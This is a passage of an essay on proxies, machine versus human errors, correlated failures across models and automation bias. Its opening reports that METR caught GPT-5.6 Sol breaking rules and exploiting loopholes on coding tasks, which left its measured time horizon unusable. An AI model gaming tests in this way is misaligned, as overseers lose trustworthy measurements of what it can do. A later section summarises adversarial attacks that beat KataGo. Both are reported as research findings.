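Test scores are also stand-ins, including those researchers use to judge AI systems. In June 2026, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates advanced AI, tried to measure the "time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that METR gave the system more than 100 coding tasks, which take people between a few minutes and a day, and estimated the length of task it could complete half the time.

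That estimate stands in for the ability to do long pieces of work, and it works only if passing a test means having done the task. METR caught GPT-5.6 Sol breaking the rules or exploiting loopholes more often than any other publicly available system it had tested with the same software. The result then depended on how METR treated those attempts, as R&D World reports:

| How METR treated cheating attempts | Estimated 50% time horizon |
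|---|---|
| As failures, its usual rule | about 11.3 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours (interval 13 to 11,400) |
| As successes | more than 270 hours |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest. The interval for the middle estimate runs from less than two days to more than five years of working time.

Each row makes a different assumption about what cheating reveals. Counting it as success credits the system with work it didn't do. Counting it as failure may be too harsh, because a system that takes a shortcut might also have been able to do the task honestly. Leaving out the attempts avoids both assumptions but discards data from several of the longest tasks, which are the most informative. METR said that none of the figures was a robust measurement. (OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post before publication.)

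### A pattern that is true and misleading

In other cases the representation includes the right facts and target, and the data are accurate, but following the pattern in them would lead to the wrong decision. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a 1990s project that tried to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat low-risk ones at home. One of the programs learned that patients with asthma had a *lower* risk of dying.

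Pneumonia patients with asthma did die less often than other pneumonia patients, because doctors knew the illness was dangerous for them and sent them straight to intensive care. A hospital that followed the rule would have sent them home without the treatment that had been keeping them alive.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 10% of pneumonia patients without asthma die, while 5% of those with asthma die when treated in intensive care and 20% would die if sent home. A program trained on past records will correctly predict a 5% risk for the next asthma patient, as long as doctors keep treating these patients the same way. The hospital needs to know the 20% figure, which is not in the records because no asthma patients were sent home.

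More records of the same kind would only have increased the program's confidence in the 5% figure. The most accurate program in the project was a neural network, a kind of program whose workings are hard to read. The researchers decided not to use it on patients. They had found the asthma rule in a simpler, readable program trained on the same data, and they feared the network had learned the rule too, along with other patterns they couldn't see.

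### Good directions from a bad map

Engineers choose how a missile warning system represents the world, so they can at least read that representation. A language model's representation forms as training adjusts the model to predict the next piece of text, so researchers have to infer what it is.

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) tried this with a map of Manhattan whose 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets they knew completely. They trained transformers, the kind of neural network behind today's language models, on directions for taxi rides. Each ride gave a starting point, a destination and a string of turns such as "north, north-east, east", but the transformers never saw the map itself. Some were trained on the shortest routes, some on slightly distorted versions of those routes, and some on rides that wandered at random.

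They gave excellent directions. Of the routes produced by the system that had learned from shortest paths, 97% were the shortest possible. Vafa and colleagues then tested whether the system recognised a place when it arrived there by another route. Two taxis at the same corner with the same destination have the same legal continuations, however each got there. The researchers also introduced detours, replacing some of the system's turns with random legal ones:

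| Training rides | Treated same corner alike | Valid routes, no detours | Valid, 1% of turns replaced | Valid, 75% replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 10% | 99% | 69% | 0% |
| Distorted shortest paths | 5% | 96% | 52% | 0% |
| Random walks | 50% | 99% | 99% | 74% |

A driver who knows the city can recover from one wrong turn. But when the systems trained on shortest or nearly shortest paths faced a 1% chance of a detour at each turn, they failed on about a third or more of the routes they would otherwise have got right.

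Vafa and colleagues also drew the street map that best fitted the routes produced by the system trained on random walks. Some of its streets ran in impossible directions or passed over other streets. To check whether occasional random errors could explain this, they added such errors to correct routes at the same rate as the system made mistakes. The resulting map was much closer to the real Manhattan. They concluded that even this system was far from having learned the true map.

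Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, disagree about the system trained on random walks because they examined its internal activity. From that activity, they could tell which intersection the taxi was at, with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of the intersections. They then changed the internal signal for the taxi's position to indicate a different intersection. For 94% of the intersections they could test, the system's next move was right for the new position more than half the time, so the system was using the map as well as storing it.

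On their account, the system has a good map but sometimes loses track of its position. It stores thousands of intersections in overlapping codes. When a long ride is still far from its destination, a situation that was rare in training, the signal for the correct corner weakens and another corner's signal can become stronger. In their version of the mapping test, 8.5% of rides contained an illegal turn, but this fell to 2.7% when they strengthened the signal for the correct position. They also dispute the same-corner test, because the system had placed both taxis at the right corner in all 146 pairs of routes they examined, including 94 pairs that failed the test.

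This is good evidence that wrong answers don't prove a wrong representation. But Beckmann and colleagues' results support the original verdict on the other two systems, in which they could read only 12.7% and 17.1% of the intersections to the same standard. The system trained on distorted shortest paths was as large as the one trained on random walks, so size can't explain the difference. Its training rides were less varied, and there were only a third as many (31 million against 91 million), so either could be the reason.

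Vafa and colleagues ran a similar test on language models, using puzzles about three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a single answer. But when two sets of clues left the same seating arrangements possible, GPT-4 accepted the same further clues for both only 21% of the time. The models tested are now old, and a newer one might do better. Beckmann and colleagues' objection may also apply, since Vafa and colleagues too judged a representation only by the answers.

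### Predicting planets without gravity

A representation that works for one task can be useless for another. Kepler could predict the planets' positions from the shapes of their orbits, but Newton's law of gravity also explained the orbits and applied to things other than planets. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a transformer trained on ten million simulated solar systems had learned something more like Kepler's orbits or Newton's law.

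The program predicted positions almost perfectly, explaining more than 99.99% of their variation in solar systems it had not seen. The researchers then trained it further to predict the gravitational force on each planet, and searched for the formula that best described its answers. According to Newton, the force is proportional to *m*₁*m*₂/*r*², where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses and *r* is the distance between them. In one sample of solar systems, the best-fitting formula was cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), which doesn't include the distance. Four other samples each gave a different formula, and none of them were sensible. When the researchers gave a comparison program the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search recovered Newton's law.

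They found something similar with the board game Othello. Systems trained on records of games often reconstructed the board incorrectly, but the incorrect board allowed the same next moves as the real one. The systems were trained to predict moves, and they had learned only as much about the board as that required.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced the failure with the planets to how the experiment represented space and time. The original system received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate symbols, so at the start of training two neighbouring positions were as unrelated as any other two. Liu and colleagues used ordinary numbers instead, and added noise during training to keep small errors from building up. The transformer then modelled the orbits as ellipses, as Kepler had. When they also restricted it to the most recent positions, it developed an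 internal representation of Newton's forces.

So a transformer can learn the deeper law, and the failure in 2025 was not a fixed limit of the technology. But restricting the model to recent positions helped because motion under gravity depends only on the present state, a fact physicists already knew. Someone studying an unknown law would have to guess which restrictions suit it. That choice is about how a representation relates to the world, and Smith found no formal theory of that relation.

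### People simplify too

Smith agrees with the obvious reply that people also reason on simplified representations. He thinks all reasoning has to be partial, so he would be as uneasy about a person deciding within seconds whether to destroy Europe as about a computer doing it. He suggested slowing the weapons down, which would give whoever decides more time to learn what they have overlooked.

Smith does see a difference in what we ask of people. We expect a soldier to be reliable rather than provably correct, and a court-martial can punish him for following an order he should have seen was wrong. People therefore have some practice in noticing when instructions no longer fit a situation. That doesn't tell us how well they do it, and the students who accepted invalid arguments with believable conclusions were also reasoning from their own picture of the world.

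### More context

A better reply is that today's AI systems take in far more than a radar program did. A language model has been trained on text about moonrise, Khrushchev and broken legs. If someone tells it that the professor is in plaster, it can conclude that he will probably stay at home without needing a special variable. Smith's remark that computer programs have no common sense was fair in 1985 but is much less fair now.

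This reply works best when the problem is a missing fact, but someone still has to supply that fact. Training a language model on all of the medical literature won't reveal that a particular patient stopped taking his tablets on Tuesday.

More context helps less when a system is predicting a bad stand-in for what matters. Ten times as many records would have improved the system's predictions of health costs, but costs would still have been a bad stand-in. For the asthma patients, the effect depends on the kind of context added. More hospital records would have strengthened the misleading pattern, whereas a medical textbook would have given a reason to doubt it. A language model that has read the textbook might well point out the problem, but it would have to apply that knowledge at the right moment, and Beckmann and colleagues show that a model can fail to do this even when its representation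 is accurate. More context can also make results worse, since the transformer trained on orbits came closer to Newtonian mechanics when it saw less of the past.

### Imagined broken legs

Studies of people overruling machines provide the strongest evidence against relying on people to notice what a machine has left out. Overruling seems wise in the cases of Petrov and the professor's broken leg, but people also see exceptions that aren't there. Dawes, Faust and Meehl (1989) concluded in *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* that clinicians who are free to overrule a formula find too many exceptions.

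Overruling a formula too often can lead to more errors than following it. Suppose a formula is right in 900 of 1,000 cases, and ten of its 100 errors are broken legs that an attentive person could spot. She spots all ten, but also overrules the formula in 40 other cases for irrelevant reasons. The formula was right in about 36 of those 40 and wrong in about four. She therefore corrects 14 errors and adds 36, which leaves 878 cases right. To do better than the formula, she would have to overrule it for irrelevant reasons no more than about 12 times for every ten broken legs she spots.

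*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) studied 15 companies that used a test to recommend applicants for low-skilled service jobs. Managers could overrule the recommendations, and those who overruled more of them hired workers who left sooner. Length of stay is only a stand-in for being a good employee, so managers who were looking for other qualities may have chosen better than this result suggests.

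*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) found a similar pattern among American judges deciding whether to release defendants before trial. When they overruled an algorithm's recommendation, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and most did no better than if they had overruled it at random. The other 10% did better. They seemed to make more use of relevant information that the algorithm lacked and to react less to dramatic details.

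The evidence from business forecasting is more favourable. Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009), in *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, collected more than 60,000 sales forecasts from four companies whose staff could change a computer's figure. On average, the changes improved accuracy at three of the four. Large changes tended to help, while small ones often did harm. This would make sense if people make large changes when they know something definite, such as a planned promotion, and small ones when the number merely looks wrong to them.

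People can also discount a machine's output when it malfunctions. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied staff who screened calls to an American child-welfare hotline using a risk score. For a time, a technical fault made some scores wrong. The staff were less likely to follow the wrong scores than the right ones, but they had other information about each call and may not have known about the fault.

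People who overrule a machine therefore often do worse, but how much worse depends on what information they have that the machine lacks. A manager with a hunch about an applicant has less reason to overrule it than a doctor whose patient has just told her about his tablets.

### What survives of Smith's argument

None of these replies weakens Smith's central point, that no proof or calculation carried out within a representation can show that the representation fits the world. Even a flawless program would have failed to account for the moon. The evidence on overruling is about who should correct a machine, and it doesn't show that the machine needs no correcting. It does count against the view that a person should have the last word on every decision. Smith might be read as holding that view, but he never states it, and his praise for the common sense people showed in 1960 rests on the events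 of one night.

Smith is right that we still have no general theory of how representations relate to the world, but people can test a particular representation against events, as Obermeyer and colleagues did when they compared patients' scores with their actual illnesses. Smith himself says that people normally come to trust a program because it has worked for a long time where they use it.

This kind of testing requires outcomes that people can observe and mistakes that they can survive. A hospital sees thousands of patients a year and can find out what happened to them, although even its records don't show how those patients would have done under different treatment. A missile warning system has no real attacks to learn from. Its engineers can simulate one, but they have to base the simulation on their own picture of the world, so engineers who hadn't thought of the moon would have left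 it out of the simulation too. Smith's argument is therefore strongest for decisions that are rare and can't be undone, because people can't wait to learn from experience what they left out.

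## Whether machines make mistakes that people would not

A person can correct a machine only on problems that she gets right and the machine gets wrong, so anyone who works with an AI system needs to know whether it gets the same problems wrong that she does.

In *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*, Schneier and Sanders (2025) argue that machines do make mistakes that people would not. People, they say, tend to go wrong at the edges of what they know. Someone who gets one calculus problem wrong will probably get others wrong, and will often admit that she doesn't know calculus. Societies have built safeguards around familiar human mistakes. Casinos rotate their dealers, who make mistakes if they do one task for too long, and hospital staff count the instruments after an operation. Language models, by contrast, make mistakes at seemingly random times and on any topic, and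 express them as confidently as correct answers. A model might be as likely to propose that cabbages eat goats as to fail a calculus problem.

The essay has no measurements of how errors are spread, and it also lists ways in which machines err like people, such as giving a different answer when someone rewords the question. To test the claim, we have to split it into four questions:

1. Do people and machines fail on the same problems?
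2. Do they give the same kinds of wrong answer?
3. Does low confidence warn of an error?
4. Do many copies of a system, or many different systems, fail together?

People and machines can give different wrong answers to the same problem, as when a person answers that the ball costs 10 cents and a machine gives 55 cents.

### Which problems they fail

Two reasoners who are usually right will agree on most problems by luck, so counting how often they agree isn't enough. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, measure error correlation with a number they call error consistency, which allows for this luck. Here is an invented example with 100 problems:

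| | Machine right | Machine wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person right | 62 | 18 | 80 |
| Person wrong | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

The person and the machine are both right or both wrong on 74 problems, so their observed overlap is 0.74. If their errors were unrelated, they would both be right on 0.8 × 0.7 = 56% of problems and both wrong on 0.2 × 0.3 = 6%, which gives an expected overlap of 0.62. Error consistency, written κ (kappa), is

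κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected) = (0.74 − 0.62) / (1 − 0.62) ≈ 0.32.

A κ of 0 means the errors are unrelated, and a κ of 1 means the person and the machine fail on exactly the same problems. In the example, the machine fails on 12 of the person's 20 failures, compared with the six expected by chance. The highest possible κ here is 0.74, because the machine fails on ten more problems than the person does.

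Geirhos and colleagues used the measure on image recognition. In one experiment, ten people and a set of programs named the objects in 1,280 pictures, where each object had been given the surface of something else, as if a cat had an elephant's skin. Pairs of people had an average κ of 0.33. A standard program and a person had a κ of only 0.07, while that program and another with a quite different design had 0.71. The programs' mistakes were similar to each other but hardly resembled people's. However, the programs dated from 2020 or earlier, and the pictures were deliberately strange. With plain black silhouettes, the more accurate programs made mistakes more like people's.

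*Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) compares people with language models on puzzles from a collection called ARC. In each puzzle, a few pairs of coloured grids illustrate a hidden rule, and the solver has to apply it to a new grid. An earlier project had collected answers from more than 1,700 people. LeGris and colleagues had two openly available language models attempt 400 of the puzzles ten times each, one of them at three levels of reasoning effort.

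They then compared which puzzles were hard for people and for each machine set-up, using a rank correlation, which is 1 if the order of difficulty is the same for two solvers and 0 if the orders are unrelated. The correlation was 0.30 to 0.34 between people and machines, and 0.49 to 0.82 between the machine set-ups. Three of the four set-ups were the same language model at different levels of effort, so part of the agreement between machines comes from comparing that model with itself. The most capable systems now solve nearly all of these puzzles, so the figures describe weaker systems.

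#### A Go program that loses to a ring

Averages like these can hide single problems on which people and machines differ completely. KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go, is far stronger than any person. In Go, players capture stones by surrounding them. According to *Adversarial policies in Go*, an attacking program beats KataGo in more than 97% of games with a simple trick. The attacker lets KataGo surround a small group of the attacker's stones, then surrounds the ring of stones that KataGo has made. KataGo has many chances to save the ring but doesn't take them.

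*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) reports that the attacking program loses to amateurs. One of the researchers, a Go expert, also learned its trick and beat several of the strongest programs without a computer's help.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three repairs:

| Repair | Result against newly trained attackers |
|---|---|
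| KataGo's developers added ring positions to its training | An attacker won 56% of games against the May 2024 version, even when that version searched very deeply |
| Researchers trained KataGo and an attacker against each other for nine rounds | A new attacker won 81% of games at a moderate depth of search, after less than 5% as much computation as the repair had used |
| Researchers built a Go program on a different kind of neural network | Ring attacks still beat it |

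The first two repairs stopped the original attack, but slight variations on the ring, which people find no harder, still worked. One attacker also found an unrelated weakness, a short sequence in which KataGo gives away two stones for nothing.

KataGo's developer gives a plausible explanation in a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a post about the repairs. KataGo was trained by playing against itself, and rings rarely occur in those games. The number of possible ring positions is enormous, and the program's training on ordinary fights doesn't carry over to them well enough.

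The newest version that Tseng and colleagues attacked is from May 2024, so we can't tell from their results whether today's KataGo still loses this way. The results show that a machine can fail repeatedly on a position that a novice can learn to handle in a few minutes. They don't show how common such positions are, because the attackers searched for them over a huge number of games against a frozen copy of KataGo. We can't play millions of games against an unchanging human champion, so we don't know what such a search would find in people.

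#### Common and uncommon text

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) predicted in *Embers of Autoregression* that language models, because they learn by predicting text, would do better when the question or the correct answer is the kind of text people often write. One test used a cipher that replaces each letter with the letter a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. GPT-4 decoded 51% of the messages when the hidden sentence was likely and 13% when it was unlikely. A person who counts along the alphabet letter by letter would do about equally well on both, though a person who guesses from the first few words would not.

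In a 2024 follow-up, the same researchers tested OpenAI's o1, which reasons at length before it answers. It did much better overall but was still less accurate on unlikely text than on likely text. Both systems are old by now. The tendency may well persist in current ones, but results from 2023 and 2024 can't establish that.

#### Scattered or not

On the ARC puzzles and the pictures, one system's failures predicted another's, which would not happen if machine errors were random.

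A narrower version of the claim has better support. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) looked for groups of questions that a language model gets right or wrong together, as a student who has forgotten her trigonometry will fail several trigonometry questions. When one system produced each answer independently, Ali found no detectable grouping. Grouping appeared when all the questions in a run shared the same random starting number or the same worked examples, which are features of the test set-up. Across 24 systems, the largest pattern beyond overall skill was a preference for certain answer letters, and it came from one small system.

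So one wrong answer from a language model doesn't seem to mean that it is temporarily worse at that topic, as it might with a student. But a system can still fail the same hard questions on every run, and a test of whether failures rise and fall together would not detect that.

People and machines fail on partly different problems. The overlap in their failures is larger than chance on the ARC puzzles and close to chance on the strangest pictures. I would put more weight on the puzzle results because they involve reasoning and language models, but they come from one study of two systems.

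### Which wrong answers they give

κ treats two wrong answers as agreement even if they have nothing in common. Whether the answers themselves look human is a separate matter, and here the evidence for similarity is stronger.

In an earlier experiment, 60% of people got this puzzle wrong. Either Mary has an ace and some other player has a king, or John has a queen and some other player has a jack. Sally has a king. Does it follow that Mary has an ace? They said yes, but it doesn't follow, because Sally could have a king even if John has a queen.

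According to one theory, people make this mistake because they treat the alternatives as possible answers to a question and drop any that new information doesn't seem to match. Sally's king matches the alternative with Mary's ace, so they drop the one with John. Richardson, Kearns and colleagues (*Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning*, 2025) used the theory to generate 383 problems on which it predicts people will commit a fallacy, and gave them to 38 language models.

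The systems got 41% of the problems right on average, ranging from 19% to 92%. The researchers ranked them by their scores on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers. Higher-ranked systems were no more accurate on these problems, but a larger share of their wrong answers matched the predicted fallacy (a rank correlation of 0.36). Reversing the order of the premises, which makes no logical difference, removed many of the fallacies. The order of premises affects people too.

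The correlation is weak: at 0.36, it accounts for only about 13% of the variation between systems. If stronger systems made just as many errors as weaker ones, and a larger share of those errors were human fallacies, they should have committed more human fallacies in total. Oddly, Richardson and colleagues found no significant sign of that. No people attempted these 383 problems, so the study compares machines with a theory about people. The systems date from early 2025 or before.

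#### One word changed

Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, gave 142 people and 46 language models the same problems, each a short everyday scene with two possible completions. In one, soup is on the stove, Ali turns on the stove, and the soup gets warmer or colder. People and models almost always choose "warmer". If the soup is on the table instead, it should get colder, but both often still choose "warmer".

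Small changes in content mattered a great deal. 79% of people saw that coffee on the table would get colder, but fewer than 1% saw that stew would. People were right on 71% of all the problems, while gemma-4-12b, a small language model that best matched the pattern of their answers, was right on 61%.

When the researchers repeated the problems that a second group of people had got wrong, those people tended to make the same mistakes again, and they wrote down reasons for them, so these weren't just lapses of attention.

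Some of the mistakes are defensible, though. A reader could sensibly suppose that Ali turned on the stove in order to heat the stew, and Studdiford and Lupyan concede that their problems are somewhat ambiguous. The headline match between people and gemma-4-12b, a correlation of 0.89, also compares averages over whole categories of problem. For individual scenes that differed only in the object, the correlation was 0.40, not far from what LeGris and colleagues found with puzzles. And because each problem had only two options, a person and a machine who both failed were bound to give the same wrong answer. (The paper is also inconsistent about its own size. Its methods section gives 25 systems rather than 46, and 49 people in the second group rather than 70.)

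Studdiford and Lupyan then identified parts of gemma-4-12b that responded to the content of a scene, such as whether it mentioned a painting or a mountain, and parts that responded to its structure, such as whether something was north or south. Switching off the content parts made the model's answers much less like people's, while switching off the structure parts had less effect. This explains why the model's answers resemble people's, but it can't show that people's brains work the same way.

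The stew example makes one well-known chatbot failure look less strange. In 2026 people shared a question about whether someone who wants to wash her car should walk or drive to a car wash a very short distance away. Some chatbots told her to walk, although the car has to get there too. A short distance usually means walking, just as a lit stove usually means warm food, and in both cases the wrong answer follows the usual pattern and overlooks the one fact that matters. This is a mistake that people would not make only if they avoid it when they read the same words, and the stew example should make us careful about assuming that they do. A single famous question is also a poor guide to current systems, because a developer can correct the answer to it without correcting the tendency that produced the mistake.

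#### The same kinds of mistake on different puzzles

LeGris and colleagues have the most detailed evidence on wrong answers, because an ARC puzzle lets the solver draw any grid. For each puzzle, they started with a short computer program that solves it correctly. For each wrong grid, they had a language model propose small edits to that program, and kept the edits that made it produce exactly that grid.

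In one puzzle, the solver has to colour the odd shape red and the rest blue. A common wrong answer came from colouring the rightmost shape red, a rule that fits the first two examples but fails on the third. This kind of mistake, doing the right thing on the basis of the wrong feature, was the most common one for people and machines alike:

| | Accuracy | Wrong answers reproduced | Of those, based on the wrong feature |
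|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 49% | 45% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 81% | 51% | 64% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, high effort | 72% | 54% | 62% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, medium effort | 51% | 59% | 49% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, low effort | 25% | 63% | 43% |

People and machines also tended to adopt rules simpler than the correct one. The researchers then trained programs to tell human errors from machine errors. Given one of each, the programs picked out the machine's error 68% to 77% of the time for the two weaker set-ups. For the two set-ups that were more accurate than people, the programs were right 57% to 63% of the time, only slightly better than chance.

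This analysis did not work for about half of the wrong answers, and those may include the strangest ones. The researchers had also filtered out human answers that looked like slips in execution. A language model both proposed the edits and sorted the errors, so it may have identified familiar patterns where there were none.

A much broader survey, *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas* (Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues, 2026), sorted about 7,000 failures by 83 language models into 17 kinds. Logical errors were the most common, followed by leaving out something the question had asked for. Both sound like mistakes people make, but the survey included no people, so it can't show whether machines make mistakes that people would not.

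#### Do stronger systems err more like people?

Richardson and colleagues found that the errors of stronger systems looked more like human errors, but in Studdiford and Lupyan's study the strongest systems resembled people less. DeepSeek-R1 got 90% of the everyday scenes right and GPT-5.2 got 87%, compared with 71% for people.

The two results measure different things. Suppose an old system makes 40 errors, ten of which are typical human fallacies, and a new one makes ten errors, six of which are. The share of errors that are human fallacies has risen from 25% to 60%. But the new system is right on many problems that people get wrong, so its overall pattern of right and wrong answers is less like theirs. Studdiford and Lupyan say that this is why the strongest systems matched people less well. A better system would then leave its user fewer errors to catch, but a larger share of them would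 be errors she is likely to make herself.

I think Schneier and Sanders are mostly mistaken about the wrong answers language models give when they reason through a problem with a tempting answer. KataGo's mistakes with rings of stones are an exception, and there are surely others.

### Whether low confidence warns of the error

Schneier and Sanders contrast a person who says "I don't know" about calculus with a machine that sounds sure of everything. People often do give a warning like this when they lack knowledge, but they mostly don't when a wrong answer is tempting. People who fell for the 10-cent answer thought the problem was easy, and people who worked on the law-school problems without AI were nearly as confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

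A language model's confidence can mean the tone of its reply, which a developer or a user can change with an instruction, as Shaw and Nave did. It can also mean how strongly the model leans towards one option over another. The model gives each possible next word a score, and the gap between the scores of two options measures that leaning.

In Studdiford and Lupyan's figures, gemma-4-12b favoured the right answer by an average of 15.7 points on scenes where an action has its normal effect, which corresponds to odds of millions to one. On scenes where an action should not change an object's position, the average was −1.0, close to no preference, though an average near zero can hide strong preferences in both directions. On questions about whether a nearby object is north or south of someone, the average was −7.3, or odds of about 1,500 to one in favour of the wrong answer. People answered 58%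 of those questions correctly.

So the scores did vary with the problem, and the system was not equally sure of everything. But a user who took a strong preference as a sign of truth would have been badly misled on the compass questions. These are averages for one small system, and they don't measure how well calibrated it is. A proper comparison would give the same problems to people and to current systems and check the calibration of both. Until someone does that, the claim that machines are worse than people at signalling their errors remains plausible but unproven. The advice not to trust a confident tone is sound for both machines and people.

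### Whether many copies fail together

Suppose a hundred people each estimate the cost of repairing a damaged car, and each is typically off by $100. If their errors are independent, the high guesses partly cancel the low ones, and the average is typically off by only $10. If copies of one AI system all make the same $100 error, their average is off by $100 no matter how many copies there are.

Most real cases fall in between. If each of *n* estimates has a typical error σ, and any two errors have a correlation of *r*, the typical error of the average is

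σ × √(*r* + (1 − *r*)/*n*).

With a hundred estimates and σ = $100, this gives $10 when *r* is 0, $33 when it is 0.1 and $55 when it is 0.3. Even a modest correlation removes much of the benefit of asking many reasoners, and adding more barely helps.

People's errors aren't independent either, so a majority vote can correct individual slips but not a bias that most voters share. Most of the students Evans and colleagues tested accepted invalid arguments with believable conclusions, and a hundred people voting on the stew example would almost certainly have got it wrong.

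Asking copies of one system the same question repeatedly can cancel out errors that vary from run to run, but it doesn't help with questions that the system gets wrong nearly every time.

#### Different systems, same answers

Using several systems from different companies looks like a way out. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested this on two large collections of multiple-choice answers:

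| Collection | Language models | Questions | Same wrong answer when both were wrong | Expected if they chose at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Systems agreed more with one another when they came from the same company or had the same underlying design. Accurate systems also agreed more with one another, even when they had neither in common.

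The random baseline may exaggerate how specific the agreement is to machines. Question writers include tempting wrong options on purpose, and people would converge on those too. If the answer key is wrong on some questions, good systems will agree on an answer that is marked as an error, which would raise agreement especially among the most accurate ones. Kim and colleagues had no human answers to compare, so their figures show that machines make the same mistakes as each other, but not that they do so more than people.

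A more recent test suggests that the problem persists. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), language models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 systems was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single system was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%, but that overstates the group's ability, since with 15 attempts at least one will often be right by luck. The vote also counted weaker systems equally with the best one, which would lower its score even without shared errors. Still, voting should help a great deal when errors are independent, and here it did worse than the best system alone.

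Most such studies record one answer per system, so when two systems give the same wrong answer, researchers can't tell whether they share a stable misconception or both slipped by chance. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) proposes a measure that can help. Each system answers every question five times, which gives 25 pairings of answers for any two systems. The measure is the share of pairings with the same wrong answer, out of all pairings in which at least one system is wrong. Suppose B and D are both wrong answers to a question. One system answers B three times and is right twice, while another answers B twice, D twice and is right once. They give the same wrong answer in 3 × 2 = 6 pairings and are both right in 2 × 1 = 2, which leaves 23 pairings with at least one error. The score is 6 out of 23, or 26%. Two systems that both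 answered B every time would score 100%.

Different Go programs also share a weakness. The ring attack that researchers developed against KataGo works on other top programs too. Tseng and colleagues suspect this is because the programs all learn by self-play.

Shared failure across copies has the firmest support of the four parts of Schneier and Sanders's claim, though they hardly discuss it. It is less certain that machines fail together more than people do. Only the image experiment compared people with each other, machines with each other, and people with machines on the same items, and it found much more agreement between machines. Someone needs to repeat it with current language models.

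#### Who bears the error

Shared errors also concentrate harm on the same people. Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which up to 20 firms each interview the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms ranked people at random, only 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%, would get no interviews. When each firm used a language model picked at random from a set of 20, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants were presumably a poor fit, and firms that judged well would also have rejected them. But applicants whom the systems all misjudge in the same way can't get around the error by trying another firm, as they could after meeting one careless recruiter.

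When every copy of a program shares an error, a developer who finds it can correct them all at once, whereas a hundred recruiters with the same prejudice would each need to change their minds. KataGo's developers had that advantage and knew exactly which mistake they were trying to remove, but after more than a year of extra training on rings, a new attacker still won more than half of its games against KataGo.

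## Why people miss machine errors

KataGo's developers knew which mistake to look for, but someone reading an AI system's diagnosis or legal summary usually doesn't know whether it contains a mistake, so she has to decide how carefully to check it.

Psychologists studied this problem in cockpits long before chatbots existed, and called it automation bias. It leads to two kinds of error. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the machine didn't flag it. In an error of commission, a person follows a wrong instruction from the machine, either without checking other information or despite information that contradicts it.

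### Students in a simulated cockpit

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people doing a simulated flight task with and without a computer's advice. Skitka gives the details in *Automation*, a report to NASA on what is evidently the same experiment. Eighty students used a joystick to track a moving target while watching gauges and a map. They had to press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point. Half of them had an automated aid that announced these events and recommended a response. According to the instructions, the gauges and map were always right but the aid could be wrong.

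Over 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction six times. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41%), while students without it missed 0.18 of them (3%). Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions (65%).

Over all 100 events in the 1999 paper, students with the aid gave more correct responses than those without it, 88.7 against 83.7. According to its abstract, people without the aid outperformed those with it, which is true of the six unannounced events. Students with the aid gave about 11 more correct responses on the 88 ordinary events and about six fewer on the other 12. So an aid can make people much worse at noticing its failures and still be worth having, if the failures are rare and no more harmful than other mistakes.

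Professional pilots made similar errors. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights in which a display showed a false engine fire message. The researchers had reminded the pilots of five other signs of fire they could check, but nearly all of them shut down the engine. In a questionnaire afterwards, the pilots said that the message alone wasn't enough to diagnose a fire.

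People may miss a computer's errors because they read the gauges but trust the computer more, or because they never read the gauges. To find out which, Skitka asked 70 students to imagine an aircraft whose computer reports a fire in one engine while the gauges show that the other engine is failing. She told them how reliable each source was and varied the figures. The students mostly sided with the more reliable source and showed no overall preference for the computer, which suggests that the students in the simulator went wrong because they didn't check the gauges. This evidence is indirect, because comparing two percentages on paper takes far less effort than watching gauges while steering.

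In another of Skitka's experiments, students working in pairs made about as many errors of both kinds as students working alone. In the original experiment, students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and map made more errors. People may leave the checking to a colleague in the same way.

### Radiologists with false suggestions

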